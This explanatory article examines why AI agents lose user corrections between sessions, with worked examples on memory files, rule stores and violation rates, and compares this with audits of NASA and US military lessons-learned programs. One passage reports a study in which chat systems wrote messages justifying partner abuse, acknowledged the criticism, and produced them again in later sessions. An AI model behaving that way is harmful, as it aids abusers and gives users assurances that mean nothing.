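# Making corrections persist across sessions for AI agents: what lessons-learned programs teach

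## Why do AI agents forget corrections between sessions?

An AI agent is a language model run by software that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a program or drafting a financial report. Users often correct agents, but a correction usually lasts only until the conversation ends. The next day, the agent makes the same mistake and the user repeats the correction. Large organizations had a similar problem long before language models existed. They built databases of lessons from past projects, but auditors found little evidence that later projects used them.

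Corrections are a large part of working with an agent. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. Including interruptions, the share is about half. The figure is rough because the developers had all opted into public logging and a language model did the labelling, and many of the complaints presumably concerned only the job at hand. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 32 long transcripts from one person's two months of daily work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which they could pair a correction with behavior that violated it.

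### Weights, context window and session

A language model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context window, which is the text the model can read while it produces that output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the training data. An agent's window holds the conversation so far, the files it has opened, the results of its commands and any standing instructions. The software sends all of this to the model again at every turn, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains.

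A session is one continuous run of work with an agent, and it starts with an empty context window. A correction can work within a session because it is still in the text that the software keeps sending to the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a new session begins "without the conversation history from previous sessions". The old transcript stays on the user's disk, and the user can resume the session from it. This restores the correction, but it also restores the rest of the conversation, which takes up space in the limited context window. When the window fills up, the software replaces earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation, so a correction can be lost even while the session is still open.

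Correcting a model in conversation does not change its weights, so an apology is not evidence that it will behave differently in later sessions. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) audited six chat systems by asking them for messages in which an abuser justifies the digital abuse of a partner. When a system complied, they told it in the same conversation that the message was harmful, and it acknowledged the criticism. They then repeated the original prompts in fresh sessions, the last of them seven days later. Between 96 and 100 percent of the prompts that had produced a harmful message did so again.

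*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists three obstacles to retraining a model after each correction: it requires training infrastructure, it may damage the model's existing abilities, and every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Most agents therefore run on fixed weights, and whatever they learn from users has to be stored outside the model.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning as an update U that takes the model's weights θ, the state s stored outside the model, and a new experience e, such as a conversation containing a correction. The update returns new weights, a new stored state, or both. With fixed weights, U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), where s′ is the changed stored state. An agent without memory returns (θ, s) unchanged. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for changing s and leaving θ alone, but acknowledges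 that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

### Corrections, facts and instructions for one task

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to draft a quarterly report for a client in Toronto. The draft gives revenue as "$4.2 million", and the consultant replies, "Put the currency code next to every amount in client reports." The agent changes the figure to "CAD 4.2 million" and corrects the other amounts. The next morning, the consultant starts a new session to draft a report for a client in Singapore, and the agent again writes amounts with only a dollar sign.

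The consultant's remark is a correction, which here means a user's statement that the agent should have acted differently, intended to apply on later occasions too. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) discusses nearly the same remark, a request to include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts, and points out that it is easily mistaken for small talk. The paper's benchmark is structured like the example, with the agent taught a correction on one company and tested on another.

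A fact about the user is different from a correction. "The Toronto client reports in Canadian dollars" is a fact, as is the version of Python that a developer runs. A user can test whether an agent has kept a fact by asking for it. But an agent might recite the currency rule perfectly and still leave the codes out, so the user has to check the next report to see whether a correction has persisted.

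An instruction for one task may sound just like a correction. "Leave the codes out of this table, the header already has them" applies only to that table. If software stores it as a lasting rule, later tables will lack codes they need. Zhou and colleagues' system does not store task-specific instructions as lasting rules, and it keeps feedback inactive while its meaning or scope is unclear. Scope means the tasks, projects, people or conditions to which a correction applies. The consultant happened to specify "client reports", which includes the Singapore report but not an internal memo. Had the reply been "Add the currency codes", its scope would have been unclear from the words alone.

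### The steps a correction passes

The correction must pass through several steps before it can change the Singapore report. First, the agent or its software must recognize that the remark was a correction. Vahdat and Vaezipoor look for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and ask a language model when those words are inconclusive. The software must then store the correction with the right scope. "Use CAD in the Toronto report" would be too narrow, while "put a currency code next to every number" would be too broad because it would also apply to page numbers.

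The stored text must then be in the context window when the agent is writing amounts. Software that searches by similarity of meaning can miss it, because a request about a Singapore client does not resemble a rule about currency codes. Even with the rule in context, the agent may not follow it everywhere it applies, including the footnotes and the appendix. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a correction available and acting on it the access–compliance gap.

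A person or program should then check the finished report against the rule to catch any missing currency code before the client sees it. Finally, the correction must be revised or removed when circumstances change. For example, if the firm adopts a house style that states the currency once at the top of each report, the old rule starts to produce errors.

Losses at these steps multiply. Take invented numbers: the software notices 90 percent of corrections, stores 90 percent of those with the right scope, delivers 80 percent of those when they matter, and the agent follows 60 percent of what it receives. Out of 100 corrections, 90 pass the first step, 81 the second and about 65 the third. About 39 change the agent's work:

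0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.39

Most corrections fail, even though no single step in this chain looks disastrous. A developer can also use the arithmetic to see where effort would help most. Perfect noticing and perfect storage together would raise the result only to 0.48, while raising the last share from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.58. A check that caught and repaired half of the cases in which the agent ignored a delivered rule would give 0.52. The multiplication is valid only if each share refers to the corrections that passed the previous step. The product covers only success that comes through memory, but an agent may also write "SGD" out of habit.

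### Three ways to carry a correction forward

A memory file is a text file of instructions or notes that the software loads into the context window, usually at the start of a session. In Claude Code, the user can write such a file, and the agent also keeps its own notes on corrections it receives. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises users to add an entry when they find themselves typing the same correction they typed last session. The consultant would add one line about currency codes, and the model would then have it in every session, including those unrelated to reports. Anthropic describes the contents as context, not enforced configuration, so the file doesn't force the model to comply.

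A rule store is a database of corrections from which software selects the entries that seem relevant to the current task. In the store that Tablan and colleagues use, each entry has a title, content and a search query, phrased as the question a future agent would ask in the middle of a task. The currency entry might read, "When writing amounts in a client report, put the currency code next to each." Only the selected entries take up room in the context window, so the store can hold far more than a file could, but an entry that the search misses has no effect. Tablan and colleagues leave it to the agent to start the search, whereas Vahdat and Vaezipoor's software inserts rules without waiting for a request.

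Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Anthropic defines it as further training of a pretrained language model on additional data. The consultant's firm would collect examples of reports with correct currency codes and train the model on them until it used the codes by default. The rule would then take up no space in the context window and wouldn't have to be retrieved. But nobody can read or delete the rule by opening the model's weights, and unless the firm keeps separate versions of the model, the change affects everyone who uses it. A firm can combine fine-tuning with a memory file or a rule store.

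### Counting repeat violations

The three carriers can be compared by how often the user would have to repeat the correction. The repeat-violation rate is the number of later occasions on which the agent violated the correction, divided by the number on which the correction applied. Compliance is one minus this rate. The evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as an occasion. If an occasion is a whole report, a report with twelve missing codes counts as one violation. An internal memo is not counted, because the correction never covered it. Not all published figures exclude such cases. Zhou and colleagues keep every test item in the denominator, including those to which no preference applied, which can make their violation rates look lower.

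The rate means little without a comparison with an agent that has no memory, because such an agent will sometimes do the right thing anyway. How often it does depends on the task. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents without memory violated user preferences in 99 to 100 percent of rounds on the ClawArena benchmark. On the travel-planning tasks of the MemoryArena benchmark, the figure was 38 to 57 percent, depending on the model. A violation rate of 40 percent would therefore be a large improvement on ClawArena but little or no improvement on those travel-planning tasks.

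Suppose the consultant's firm tries this on 50 new client reports, again with invented numbers. The agent with the stored correction leaves out codes in 20 of them, a repeat-violation rate of 40 percent. The agent without memory leaves them out in 45 of the same 50 reports, or 90 percent. Fifty reports are only a sample of the firm's work, so the true rates may differ. The standard error of a rate p from n independent occasions is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 26 to 54 percent. The difference between the two agents is 50 points, with an interval of about 34 to 66 if the two sets of results are independent. The stored correction clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. With 4 violations in 10 reports, the same formula would give an interval from about 10 to 70 percent.

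Repeating a test adds less information than it seems to. If the firm had run 10 reports five times each, it would still have 50 results, but they wouldn't be independent, because an awkward report tends to go wrong every time. Tablan and colleagues ran 97 tasks four times each for this kind of comparison and based their uncertainty estimates on the 97 tasks, not the 388 runs.

Counting stored entries is much easier, but the count is nearly useless because it doesn't measure whether the agent follows them. In the example, the store holds one entry about currency codes whether the agent violates it in 20 reports or in none. Storing a hundred more corrections might still leave the rate at 40 percent.

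### What a lessons-learned program is

Organizations have also mistaken entries for results. A lessons-learned program is an organization's procedure for collecting, storing, sharing and applying what it learned from past work. NASA ran a well-known one around an online database that held more than 900 lessons by 2002. When the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, audited the program in *NASA* (2002), it found "no assurance" that the agency was applying the lessons to future missions.

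NASA defined a lesson as knowledge or understanding gained from experience, whether a success or a failure, and set three tests. A lesson must be significant, with a real or assumed impact on operations; valid, meaning factually correct; and applicable, meaning it identifies a specific design, process or decision that makes failures less likely or reinforces a good result. The consultant's correction passes all three. It is significant because a client who mistakes Canadian dollars for American ones may make a bad decision. NASA itself lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because navigation software used English units instead of metric ones. The correction is valid because the currency codes are correct, and it is applicable because it names the exact thing to do, which "Be more careful with money" would not.

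GAO describes the usual process in four elements: collection, verification, storage and dissemination. In verification, experts confirm that the lesson is right and find out where else it applies, which corresponds to getting a correction's scope right. Dissemination can "push" a lesson to people automatically or leave them to "pull" it out by searching, much as software can load a memory file automatically or wait for the agent to query a rule store. None of the four elements covers whether anyone followed the lesson or whether it still holds years later.

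Lessons-learned programs are a useful comparison because the person who needs a lesson often wasn't there when the organization learned it. A new project manager is in that position, and so is an agent in a new session. Organizations have also had far longer to find out which remedies work. But agents don't face all the same obstacles as people. NASA's managers told GAO that they lacked the time to submit lessons and that the agency seemed intolerant of mistakes. An agent has no career to protect, and its software can easily show it a lesson in every session. If agents still repeat corrected mistakes, lack of time and fear of blame can't fully explain why recorded lessons go unused.

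## What did audits of lessons-learned programs find?

Between 1995 and 2026, US government auditors examined how the armed forces, NASA and agencies that buy AI systems handle lessons learned. They found failures at every step. Some units never reported what they had learned, many managers never searched the databases, and some projects repeated mistakes their organization had already recorded. The evidence is strongest for reporting and searching, because auditors can count submissions and ask managers about their searches. The auditors rarely measured whether recording a lesson made the mistake less common.

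### Repeated mistakes in the US military

For GAO's *Military Training* (1995), auditors spent a year examining the programs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and of the Joint Staff, which coordinates operations involving several services. All five programs drew mainly on after-action reports, in which a unit describes what went well or badly in an exercise or operation and recommends changes. The auditors read reports in the databases, looked for recurring problems, and interviewed program managers, unit leaders and officials at training centers. For the Army, they relied mainly on an audit they had published in 1993.

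The same problems recurred in operations and exercises. During the 1990–91 Gulf War, the services had trouble sending each other air tasking orders, which give aircraft the information they need to coordinate a mission. A 1992 report noted that the Air Force used a different communications system from the other services. The problem recurred in Haiti in 1994, although military writers had warned that it could lead to friendly-fire losses. Joint Staff officials said that almost every exercise since the early 1980s had shown a lack of training on the system for planning air and sea transport.

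In 1993, the Air Force reviewed Operation Restore Hope, the US-led relief operation in Somalia. The reviewers concluded that almost every problem that occurred there was already in the joint lessons database, though this was their judgment rather than a count. "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results," they wrote. For example, the Air Force had sent a communications system to Somalia without qualified operators, just as it had in the Gulf War. Because these problems were already in the database, the failure came after the lessons were stored.

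Reading the database wouldn't have solved all of these problems. A squadron commander who found the lesson about air tasking orders couldn't give the Air Force and the Navy a common communications system. That took someone with authority and money, and most of the programs were weak at assigning such work and checking the result. The Navy didn't set up a process for tracking fixes until January 1995, and by May it hadn't used the process on any problem. GAO also found that regional commanders seldom tested their solutions in later exercises. The comparison with agents is imperfect here, because an agent can usually carry out a user's correction without anyone else's help.

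Other lessons never reached a shared database. Marine Corps officials estimated that they received fewer than half of the after-action reports on major exercises, and blamed a lack of emphasis by commanders. One Air Force command collected only five lessons from all its units' exercises and operations in 1991, because the units lacked the right software. One of its air wings didn't know the command had a program. The wing kept its own database, which included a warning about radar systems that had identified friendly aircraft as hostile. Other wings could have used that warning but had no way to see it.

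Lessons that did reach a database often didn't reach the units that could use them. One major Air Force command kept more than 4,000 lessons at its headquarters, but its units asked for information only about 30 times in 1993 and about once a week in 1994. A unit had to send a request and wait for the answer by mail. Some units didn't know that the database existed.

Wider distribution did not ensure that people used the lessons. The Marine Corps sent its lessons on CD-ROM to more than 500 organizations, yet a representative of one headquarters had worked there for over a year without meeting anyone who had used them. The Navy made its lessons available to more than 1,000 commands, units and ships, but fleet personnel told the auditors that they seldom consulted the database because they were too busy, lacked training and faced more than 4,000 reports in no order of importance. Some Atlantic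 Fleet officers felt no need for it because they learned from newsletters, message traffic and conversations with colleagues on other ships.

The Navy's database also rejected any new lesson that resembled one already stored, which removed the evidence that a problem had come back. Navy officials acknowledged that problems recurred but said they were hard to identify from the database. Only the Army routinely analyzed its lessons for trends, which helped it draw up a plan against friendly-fire incidents at its main training center. A developer who merges duplicate corrections in an agent's rule store would also lose the evidence of recurring problems unless the software counted the repeats.

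The Department of Defense generally agreed with GAO and blamed limited resources for many of the faults, but it said the Air Force didn't need to analyze trends because it acted on problems as they arose. GAO replied that this might be true of lessons held at Air Force headquarters but wasn't true of those held by the major commands. Officials at several Army schools said they used lessons to revise training and doctrine, but they didn't track what they had changed, so nobody would have known if a lesson had worked.

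### How many NASA managers used the lessons?

Under NASA's rules, managers were supposed to consult its database, the Lessons Learned Information System, before major milestones and submit significant lessons of their own. For GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), auditors sent an online questionnaire to all 192 NASA program and project managers, who oversaw about 240 programs and projects. The auditors received usable responses from 115 of the managers, or 60 percent.

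Of the managers who responded, 27 percent hadn't heard of the database before the survey. Only 23 percent had submitted a lesson in the past two years, 43 percent had not, and 30 percent said they didn't know. Many of this last group had presumably just learned that the system existed.

Searching was more common than submitting. About 84 of the 115 managers knew of the database, and 45 percent (about 52) had searched it for lessons at least once in the past two years, though only 5 percent had done so ten or more times. Only 17.5 percent (about 20) had ever applied a lesson they found there. The search and application figures may cover different periods, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough idea of how often a search led to action.

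The 17.5 percent figure comes closest to measuring whether lessons changed anyone's work, but it isn't a compliance rate. A manager who applied one lesson counts the same as one who applied fifty. The survey also didn't establish how often a stored lesson was relevant to a manager's project, so the share of relevant lessons that managers missed is unknown.

About 31 respondents hadn't heard of the database, but another 77 managers didn't complete the questionnaire. The share of all managers who hadn't heard of it could therefore be anywhere from 16 percent, if all 77 had, to 56 percent, if none had. GAO thought any bias from nonresponse was likely small because the respondents were spread across NASA's areas of work in roughly the same way as all managers.

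In the survey, about 90 percent of managers also said they were very knowledgeable about lessons from their own program. Only 15 percent said so about other programs at their own center, and none did about programs at other centers. Managers mostly learned lessons from engineering reviews, project briefings and informal talks with colleagues. These methods work well when the person who learned the lesson is present, and NASA had built the database to reach people when that person is not.

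GAO's 2002 audit found that NASA staff screened each lesson before adding it to the system, but nobody reviewed it afterwards to see whether it was still current or relevant. The office in charge counted how often people opened the system, ran a search or obtained results, but not how often a project applied a lesson. From these counts, NASA could tell whether people were using the database more, but not whether its projects were making fewer mistakes.

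Of the managers in the same audit, 36 percent said they found lessons helpful often, very often or almost always, 39 percent said sometimes, and 15 percent said seldom if ever. The rest didn't know or didn't answer. Three quarters had thus found lessons helpful at least sometimes, so the caption on GAO's chart of these data, that most managers "could not identify helpful lessons" for their program or project, is too strong. GAO's text reports that 53 percent found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time, which apparently combines "sometimes" and "seldom if ever".

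### A lesson that NASA had and did not follow

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how an organization can identify a lesson but fail to apply it. After its 1992 Mars Observer mission failed, NASA concluded that a spacecraft should send data about its condition to the ground during critical events. Yet the Mars Polar Lander, which cost $113 million to develop, could not send such data during atmospheric entry, descent and landing. NASA lost it in December 1999. A review board concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down too early because the deploying legs produced a false signal that the spacecraft had landed.

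The missing data link didn't cause the crash, but the data might have shown what did. Without it, investigators could identify only a probable cause. GAO described the omission as a decision by NASA, and the agency's own reviews attributed the Mars failures partly to tight budgets and schedules. The designers may therefore have known the lesson and judged it too expensive to follow. If so, a better search function would not have helped. GAO's account also doesn't establish whether the lesson was in the central database at the time.

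### Why managers did not use the database

Managers often complained about irrelevant entries and poor search. In GAO's survey, 58 percent said that NASA's systems didn't let them retrieve the right lessons at the right time. One respondent described weeding through irrelevant lessons to find a few "jewels". An official from one project said it took about two weeks to review the database. Another project sorted all the lessons into a matrix by function and technical discipline, and each team then checked the entries in its own field. This was a sensible way to establish where each lesson applied, but other projects would have had to repeat the work to benefit from it. NASA spent about $135,000 on the requirements and design for a better system, then ended the effort.

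Managers lacked time to search for lessons as well as to submit them, and few projects set aside hours for either. One manager warned in GAO's survey that adding another requirement to an already overwhelming schedule would doom the effort. Busy managers have a good reason to skip a two-week search if they expect it to turn up little. Of the managers surveyed, 39 percent believed that applying lessons contributed only some or little to a mission's effectiveness.

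Fear of blame also kept some lessons out of the database. "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up", one manager wrote, and others worried that reporting a failure would make them look like poor project managers. This fear also made readers doubt the lessons that were in the database, because they suspected colleagues had left out the embarrassing parts. One manager distrusted many of the tools for this reason and wanted NASA to be more candid about what had and hadn't worked.

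The complaints about irrelevant entries and poor search could also apply to an agent's rule store. The managers' suggestions included better categories, monthly messages with selected lessons, and alerts aimed at the people who could use them. One manager warned against sending everything to everyone: "Too much data inhibits information." The same concern applies to a memory file that loads every correction into every session.

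### What the Columbia investigators found

In February 2003, a year after GAO's audit, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven crew members. The investigating board found many similarities with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had made changes after Challenger, but the board wrote that "the causes of the institutional failure responsible for Challenger have not been fixed", Spaceflight Now reported. The failings it found in both accidents included "an absence of trend analysis", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. In 1995, GAO had criticized most of the military's programs for also lacking trend analysis.

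The board also reviewed more than 80 earlier assessments of NASA. An October 2003 Department of Energy presentation lists nine areas the board singled out from them, including risk management, maintenance and safety programs. The Columbia investigation found problems in all nine again. According to the presentation, NASA had no formal program to train its staff in the lessons of past mishaps.

The match between old and new findings is less striking than it sounds, partly because the nine areas are broad. A thorough investigation of any large accident would probably find some fault in risk management or maintenance. The board also started from a disaster, so it had no reason to count the old recommendations that NASA had followed successfully. Still, NASA had read outsiders' warnings about these weaknesses many times and failed to correct them.

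The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, gave an explanation that matches what managers had told GAO. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes him as saying that NASA was not a learning organization and felt that bringing up past failures tarnished its employees. Gehman contrasted this with organizations such as the nuclear Navy, which review earlier accidents when they deal with a new one.

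### NASA's database ten years later

In 2011, NASA's internal auditors returned to the same database. For the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), they surveyed the 32 flight projects that NASA had launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and the managers of 28 responded. The sample is small, but it includes nearly all of the projects.

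Sixteen of the 28 managers had used the database during their project, and 12 had contributed to it. Six of the 16 users described it as useful, and the other ten said it had provided nothing that helped them manage their projects. One manager who had found nothing of use added that "we were able to say that we had checked this box". An audit that only counted searches would have recorded that project as a success.

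NASA had meanwhile weakened its rules. In 2002, it required managers to report at each major milestone how far they had applied earlier lessons. From 2007, it required them only to analyze and archive their own lessons when the project closed. Projects often run for years and change managers, so the person closing a project may never have heard of its early problems. Only 10 of the 28 managers were familiar with the requirement to contribute lessons.

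Lessons can be put to use even when few are added to the database. One manager said the project had applied its lessons to the next satellite in the same series but left them out of the database because they were too specific to help anyone else. Other managers shared their lessons at NASA seminars or in technical reports. These lessons may have reached the right people more directly than they would have through the database.

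The number of lessons a center contributed was not closely related to its funding. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2010, NASA headquarters gave the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California $70,000 for lessons-learned work, and the laboratory contributed 35 lessons, or one per $2,000. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five, or one per $94,000. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Glenn's funding also paid for knowledge sharing across the agency and the laboratory added money of its own. It also doesn't measure whether anyone used the lessons.

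More seriously, the auditors found that six of NASA's ten centers did not cross-reference lessons with their engineering standards. Engineers have to consult standards when they design something, so they can find a lesson linked to the relevant standard without a separate search. At those six centers, an engineer could follow the standard correctly and never learn of a lesson on the same subject.

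The NASA Office of Inspector General questioned whether the lessons-learned database was worth the roughly $750,000 NASA spent on it each year. NASA's chief engineer replied that it was, citing monthly usage figures, but conceded that its benefits were hard to quantify. GAO had pointed out ten years earlier that NASA counted how often people used the database but not how often they applied its lessons. The chief engineer agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer, who would develop an agency-wide strategy that included the database by March 2013.

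### A search for "OCS"

In 2006 the US military set up the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, a database for all of its services. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) examined how the database was used for a single subject, operational contract support, which is the military's term for planning and obtaining supplies and services from private companies during operations. The Department of Defense had spent billions of dollars on such support in Iraq and Afghanistan. The auditors interviewed officials from the four services and all six regional commands, and they attended a demonstration of the database in July 2014.

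The search function accepted only single words, so users could not search for "operational contract support". A search for the abbreviation "OCS" returned 2,191 results, some of which concerned officer candidate school. The database had labels for some subjects, such as sustainment, but none for contract support, so users had no way to narrow the results. Officials at three of the six commands said they had difficulty researching the subject. Software that searches by meaning would probably handle the abbreviation better.

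Officials at US Central Command shared lessons entirely through personal relationships, e-mail and telephone calls rather than the database. Other commands stored lessons on local websites that outsiders often couldn't reach. As a result, one command struggled to write a policy for a system that tracks contractors. The commands for Europe and Africa had already written such policies, but the first command hadn't learned this from the database.

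Commands that entered a problem into the database didn't always enter the solution. After Operation Tomodachi, the US relief effort in Japan, officials at US Pacific Command recorded the need for a joint office to coordinate contracting. They used that lesson to write a new instruction on how to establish one, and helped organize a rehearsal. The lesson changed practice, but the officials never recorded the new instruction in the database, so another command with the same problem would have found a description of the problem there but not the solution.

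GAO later closed all five of its recommendations as implemented. In late 2015, the Joint Staff created a shared page for contract support in the database and introduced a standard title format that serves as a label. The Department of Defense issued new manuals and developed training. GAO closed the recommendations because these steps had been taken, and its account includes no figures on whether the commands found more lessons or repeated fewer mistakes as a result.

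### Lessons from buying AI

Some agencies still fall short at the first step, collecting lessons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. Officials described several difficulties, such as understanding the costs of AI and finding technical experts who could judge a contractor's proposal. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from these experiences.

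The White House budget office had already called on agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository. Officials at the General Services Administration, which was responsible for developing the repository, said they weren't prepared to contribute to it. Officials at all four agencies explained that their policies didn't require them to collect lessons. As a result, one agency could work out good contract terms on data rights or testing while another started from nothing. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, but GAO lists its recommendations to them as open.

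### How far the audits can be trusted

The audits mostly measured use and opinion. Only the 1995 audit compared reports over many years to find repeated mistakes, and it gives no rates. For example, it reports that Marine Corps units kept placing artillery and other indirect fire on or behind friendly forces during nine years of exercises. It doesn't give the number of exercises in which this happened or the number in which it could have happened, and both are needed to calculate a repeat-violation rate.

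The auditors also had no comparison group, because nobody could rerun an operation like the one in Somalia without a lessons-learned program. They therefore could not tell whether the armed forces repeated mistakes less often with their databases than they would have without them.

Auditors also look for faults. Congress requested the NASA audit after the agency had lost two Mars spacecraft, and the Columbia board was formed only because of an accident. When a lesson works, the problem tends to disappear from later reports, so auditors who search those reports for recurring problems miss the success. We therefore can't use the audits to estimate what share of recorded lessons failed, but they do show that many failed, and at which steps.

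| Audit or investigation | Step of failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1995, US military | Recording, delivery and acting on known problems | Marine Corps officials received less than half of after-action reports; one Air Force command had over 4,000 lessons and about one request a week; the database already held almost every problem seen in Somalia |
| GAO, 2001, and GAO, 2002, NASA | Recording, delivery, application and revision | 23 percent of managers had submitted a lesson in two years; 27 percent had not heard of the database; 17.5 percent had applied a lesson from it; nobody reviewed old entries |
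| Columbia board, 2003, NASA | Acting on known problems | Problems recurred in all nine areas that the board singled out from earlier assessments |
| NASA Office of Inspector General, 2012 | Recording, delivery and application | 12 of 28 managers contributed, 16 used the database and 6 found it useful; 6 of 10 centers did not link lessons to engineering standards |
| GAO, 2015, joint military database | Recording and delivery | Most services were not generally collecting lessons on contract support; a search for "OCS" gave 2,191 results, including some on officer candidate school |
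| GAO, 2026, AI purchases | Recording | None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons |

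## What made some organizational lessons change practice?

The clearest success in GAO's 1995 audit of the armed forces was the Army's work on friendly fire. At the Army's National Training Center in California, observers and electronic instruments record units fighting mock battles. The Army studied the friendly-fire incidents recorded there from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents at the center fell by more than 50 percent.

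The Army's lessons-learned center employed about 25 analysts, more people than the other services had for this work. The Marine Corps program had four full-time staff, and two officers and a civilian ran the Navy's. The Army also counted how often a mistake occurred before and after acting to correct it, and GAO describes no other program that did so.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall the plan caused. GAO's summary dates the fall from the start of the plan, but a later chapter dates it from 1990, when the period the Army studied began. If the later chapter is right, some of the improvement may have come before the plan. GAO also doesn't give the number of incidents, which matters because chance could easily explain a fall from 10 to 5 but hardly one from 100 to 50. It doesn't say whether the center held as many exercises in the later years. The Army may also have picked friendly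 fire because it had just been unusually common, and better years tend to follow unusually bad ones even if nobody intervenes.

Unlike the other programs, this one could therefore show that a known problem became less common, but not that the plan was the reason. GAO doesn't describe what the plan contained, so another organization couldn't copy it. Studies of single methods give a better idea of what works.

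### Delivering a lesson during the task

*Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (Aha, Weber and colleagues, 2001) draws on conversations with staff at the Navy, NASA, the Department of Energy and other organizations with lessons databases. It reports, as the auditors did, that the intended users didn't use the databases. Even people with time to search have to think of looking at the right moment and then interpret the lesson correctly. If an organization e-mails lessons to its staff instead, they have to remember the e-mail weeks later.

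Aha and colleagues built the lessons into planning software. Each lesson includes the task it concerns, the conditions under which it applies, a suggested change and the event it came from. For example, one lesson is to add a third to the standard inventory of medical supplies if the climate is tropical. While the planner works, the software compares the current task and conditions with the stored lessons and shows only those that match closely enough. If the planner accepts a suggestion, the software changes the plan.

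The test used 100 imaginary evacuations of civilians and 11 lessons from the Navy's database. The software planned each evacuation with and without the lessons, and a second program estimated how each plan would turn out. With lessons, the average operation took about 33 hours instead of 40. Casualties among evacuees fell from 11.5 to 8.7 percent, and among friendly forces from 9.4 to 6.6 percent.

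These figures are weak evidence about real planners. The users were simulated, so the test couldn't show how often a busy officer would dismiss a suggestion. Aha and colleagues also wrote the program that scored the plans and based it on the available lessons, so plans that followed the lessons were likely to score well. The difference in duration was not significant at the usual 5 percent level, even on a one-sided test (t = 1.60, 99 degrees of freedom). Aha and colleagues had wanted to compare automatic delivery with searching, but they found it too difficult to simulate a person using a search tool, so they compared it with having no lessons at all. Weber and Aha (2003), in *Intelligent delivery of military lessons learned*, again reported better plans with automatic delivery.

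Hospitals provide evidence from real workplaces. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled studies of prompts, defaults and similar measures that encourage clinicians to ask patients what they want from their treatment. In the randomized trials, these measures multiplied the odds of the desired behavior by 2.2, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 3.2. If 20 percent of patients would otherwise have had the discussion, about 35 percent would have it with the measures in place. The effect on later steps was less reliable. Only five of the 19 studies that counted referrals to palliative care found a significant increase.

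A prompt of this kind concerns one action that the hospital chose in advance. With a lessons database, the right entry has to be found among thousands, and it may share few words with the task. *Just in Time Lessons Learned* (Waisel, Regian and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with two raids in Iraq. In Baghdad, an informant reports heavy boxes going into a house, and soldiers raid it and find rifles. In Mosul, a patrol sees large packages going into a house, and soldiers raid it and find stolen cigarettes. The stories follow the same pattern, but a search for "boxes" or "weapons" would miss the second one, and a search for "raid" would return many irrelevant stories. Their prototype compared sequences of events instead. Finding the right rule in an agent's store is difficult for the same reason.

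### Changing the procedure instead of reminding people

People often fail to do what they know they should. Patients on ventilators have better outcomes with small breaths than with large ones. *Increasing compliance with low tidal volume ventilation in the ICU* (Bourdeaux, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) reports that most clinicians say they use small breaths, yet most patients never receive them. Another lecture would tell these clinicians something they already believe.

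Patient-safety specialists therefore rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people's memory and attention. After a serious incident, a hospital usually carries out a root cause analysis, an investigation that looks for the underlying causes and recommends changes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, developed a widely used ranking of such recommendations. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, used a version with three levels:

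- Strong actions change the system. Examples are altering a building, standardizing equipment, removing unnecessary steps, or adding a forcing function, a design that stops people from continuing until they have done the required step.
- Medium actions improve the system but still rely on people to comply. Checklists, software changes, extra staff and audits are in this group.
- Weak actions try to change people's behavior directly, through training, warnings, new written policies or double checks.

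For the consultant's firm, an e-mail to its human staff about currency codes would be a weak fix. A checklist for each report would be a medium one, and a report template that rejects any amount without a code would be a strong one.

Hospitals choose weak actions more often than strong ones. Kwok and colleagues classified all 760 recommendations from 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals over two years, and rated 2 percent strong, 15 percent medium and 82 percent weak. Training and education made up 61 percent. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, classified 1,137 recommendations in the Australian state of Victoria and rated 8 percent strong, 44 percent medium and 48 percent weak. In 72 percent of the Victorian investigations, the team made no strong recommendation. The real difference between the two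 places may be smaller, because Kwok and colleagues adapted the categories and almost two thirds of their incidents were medication errors.

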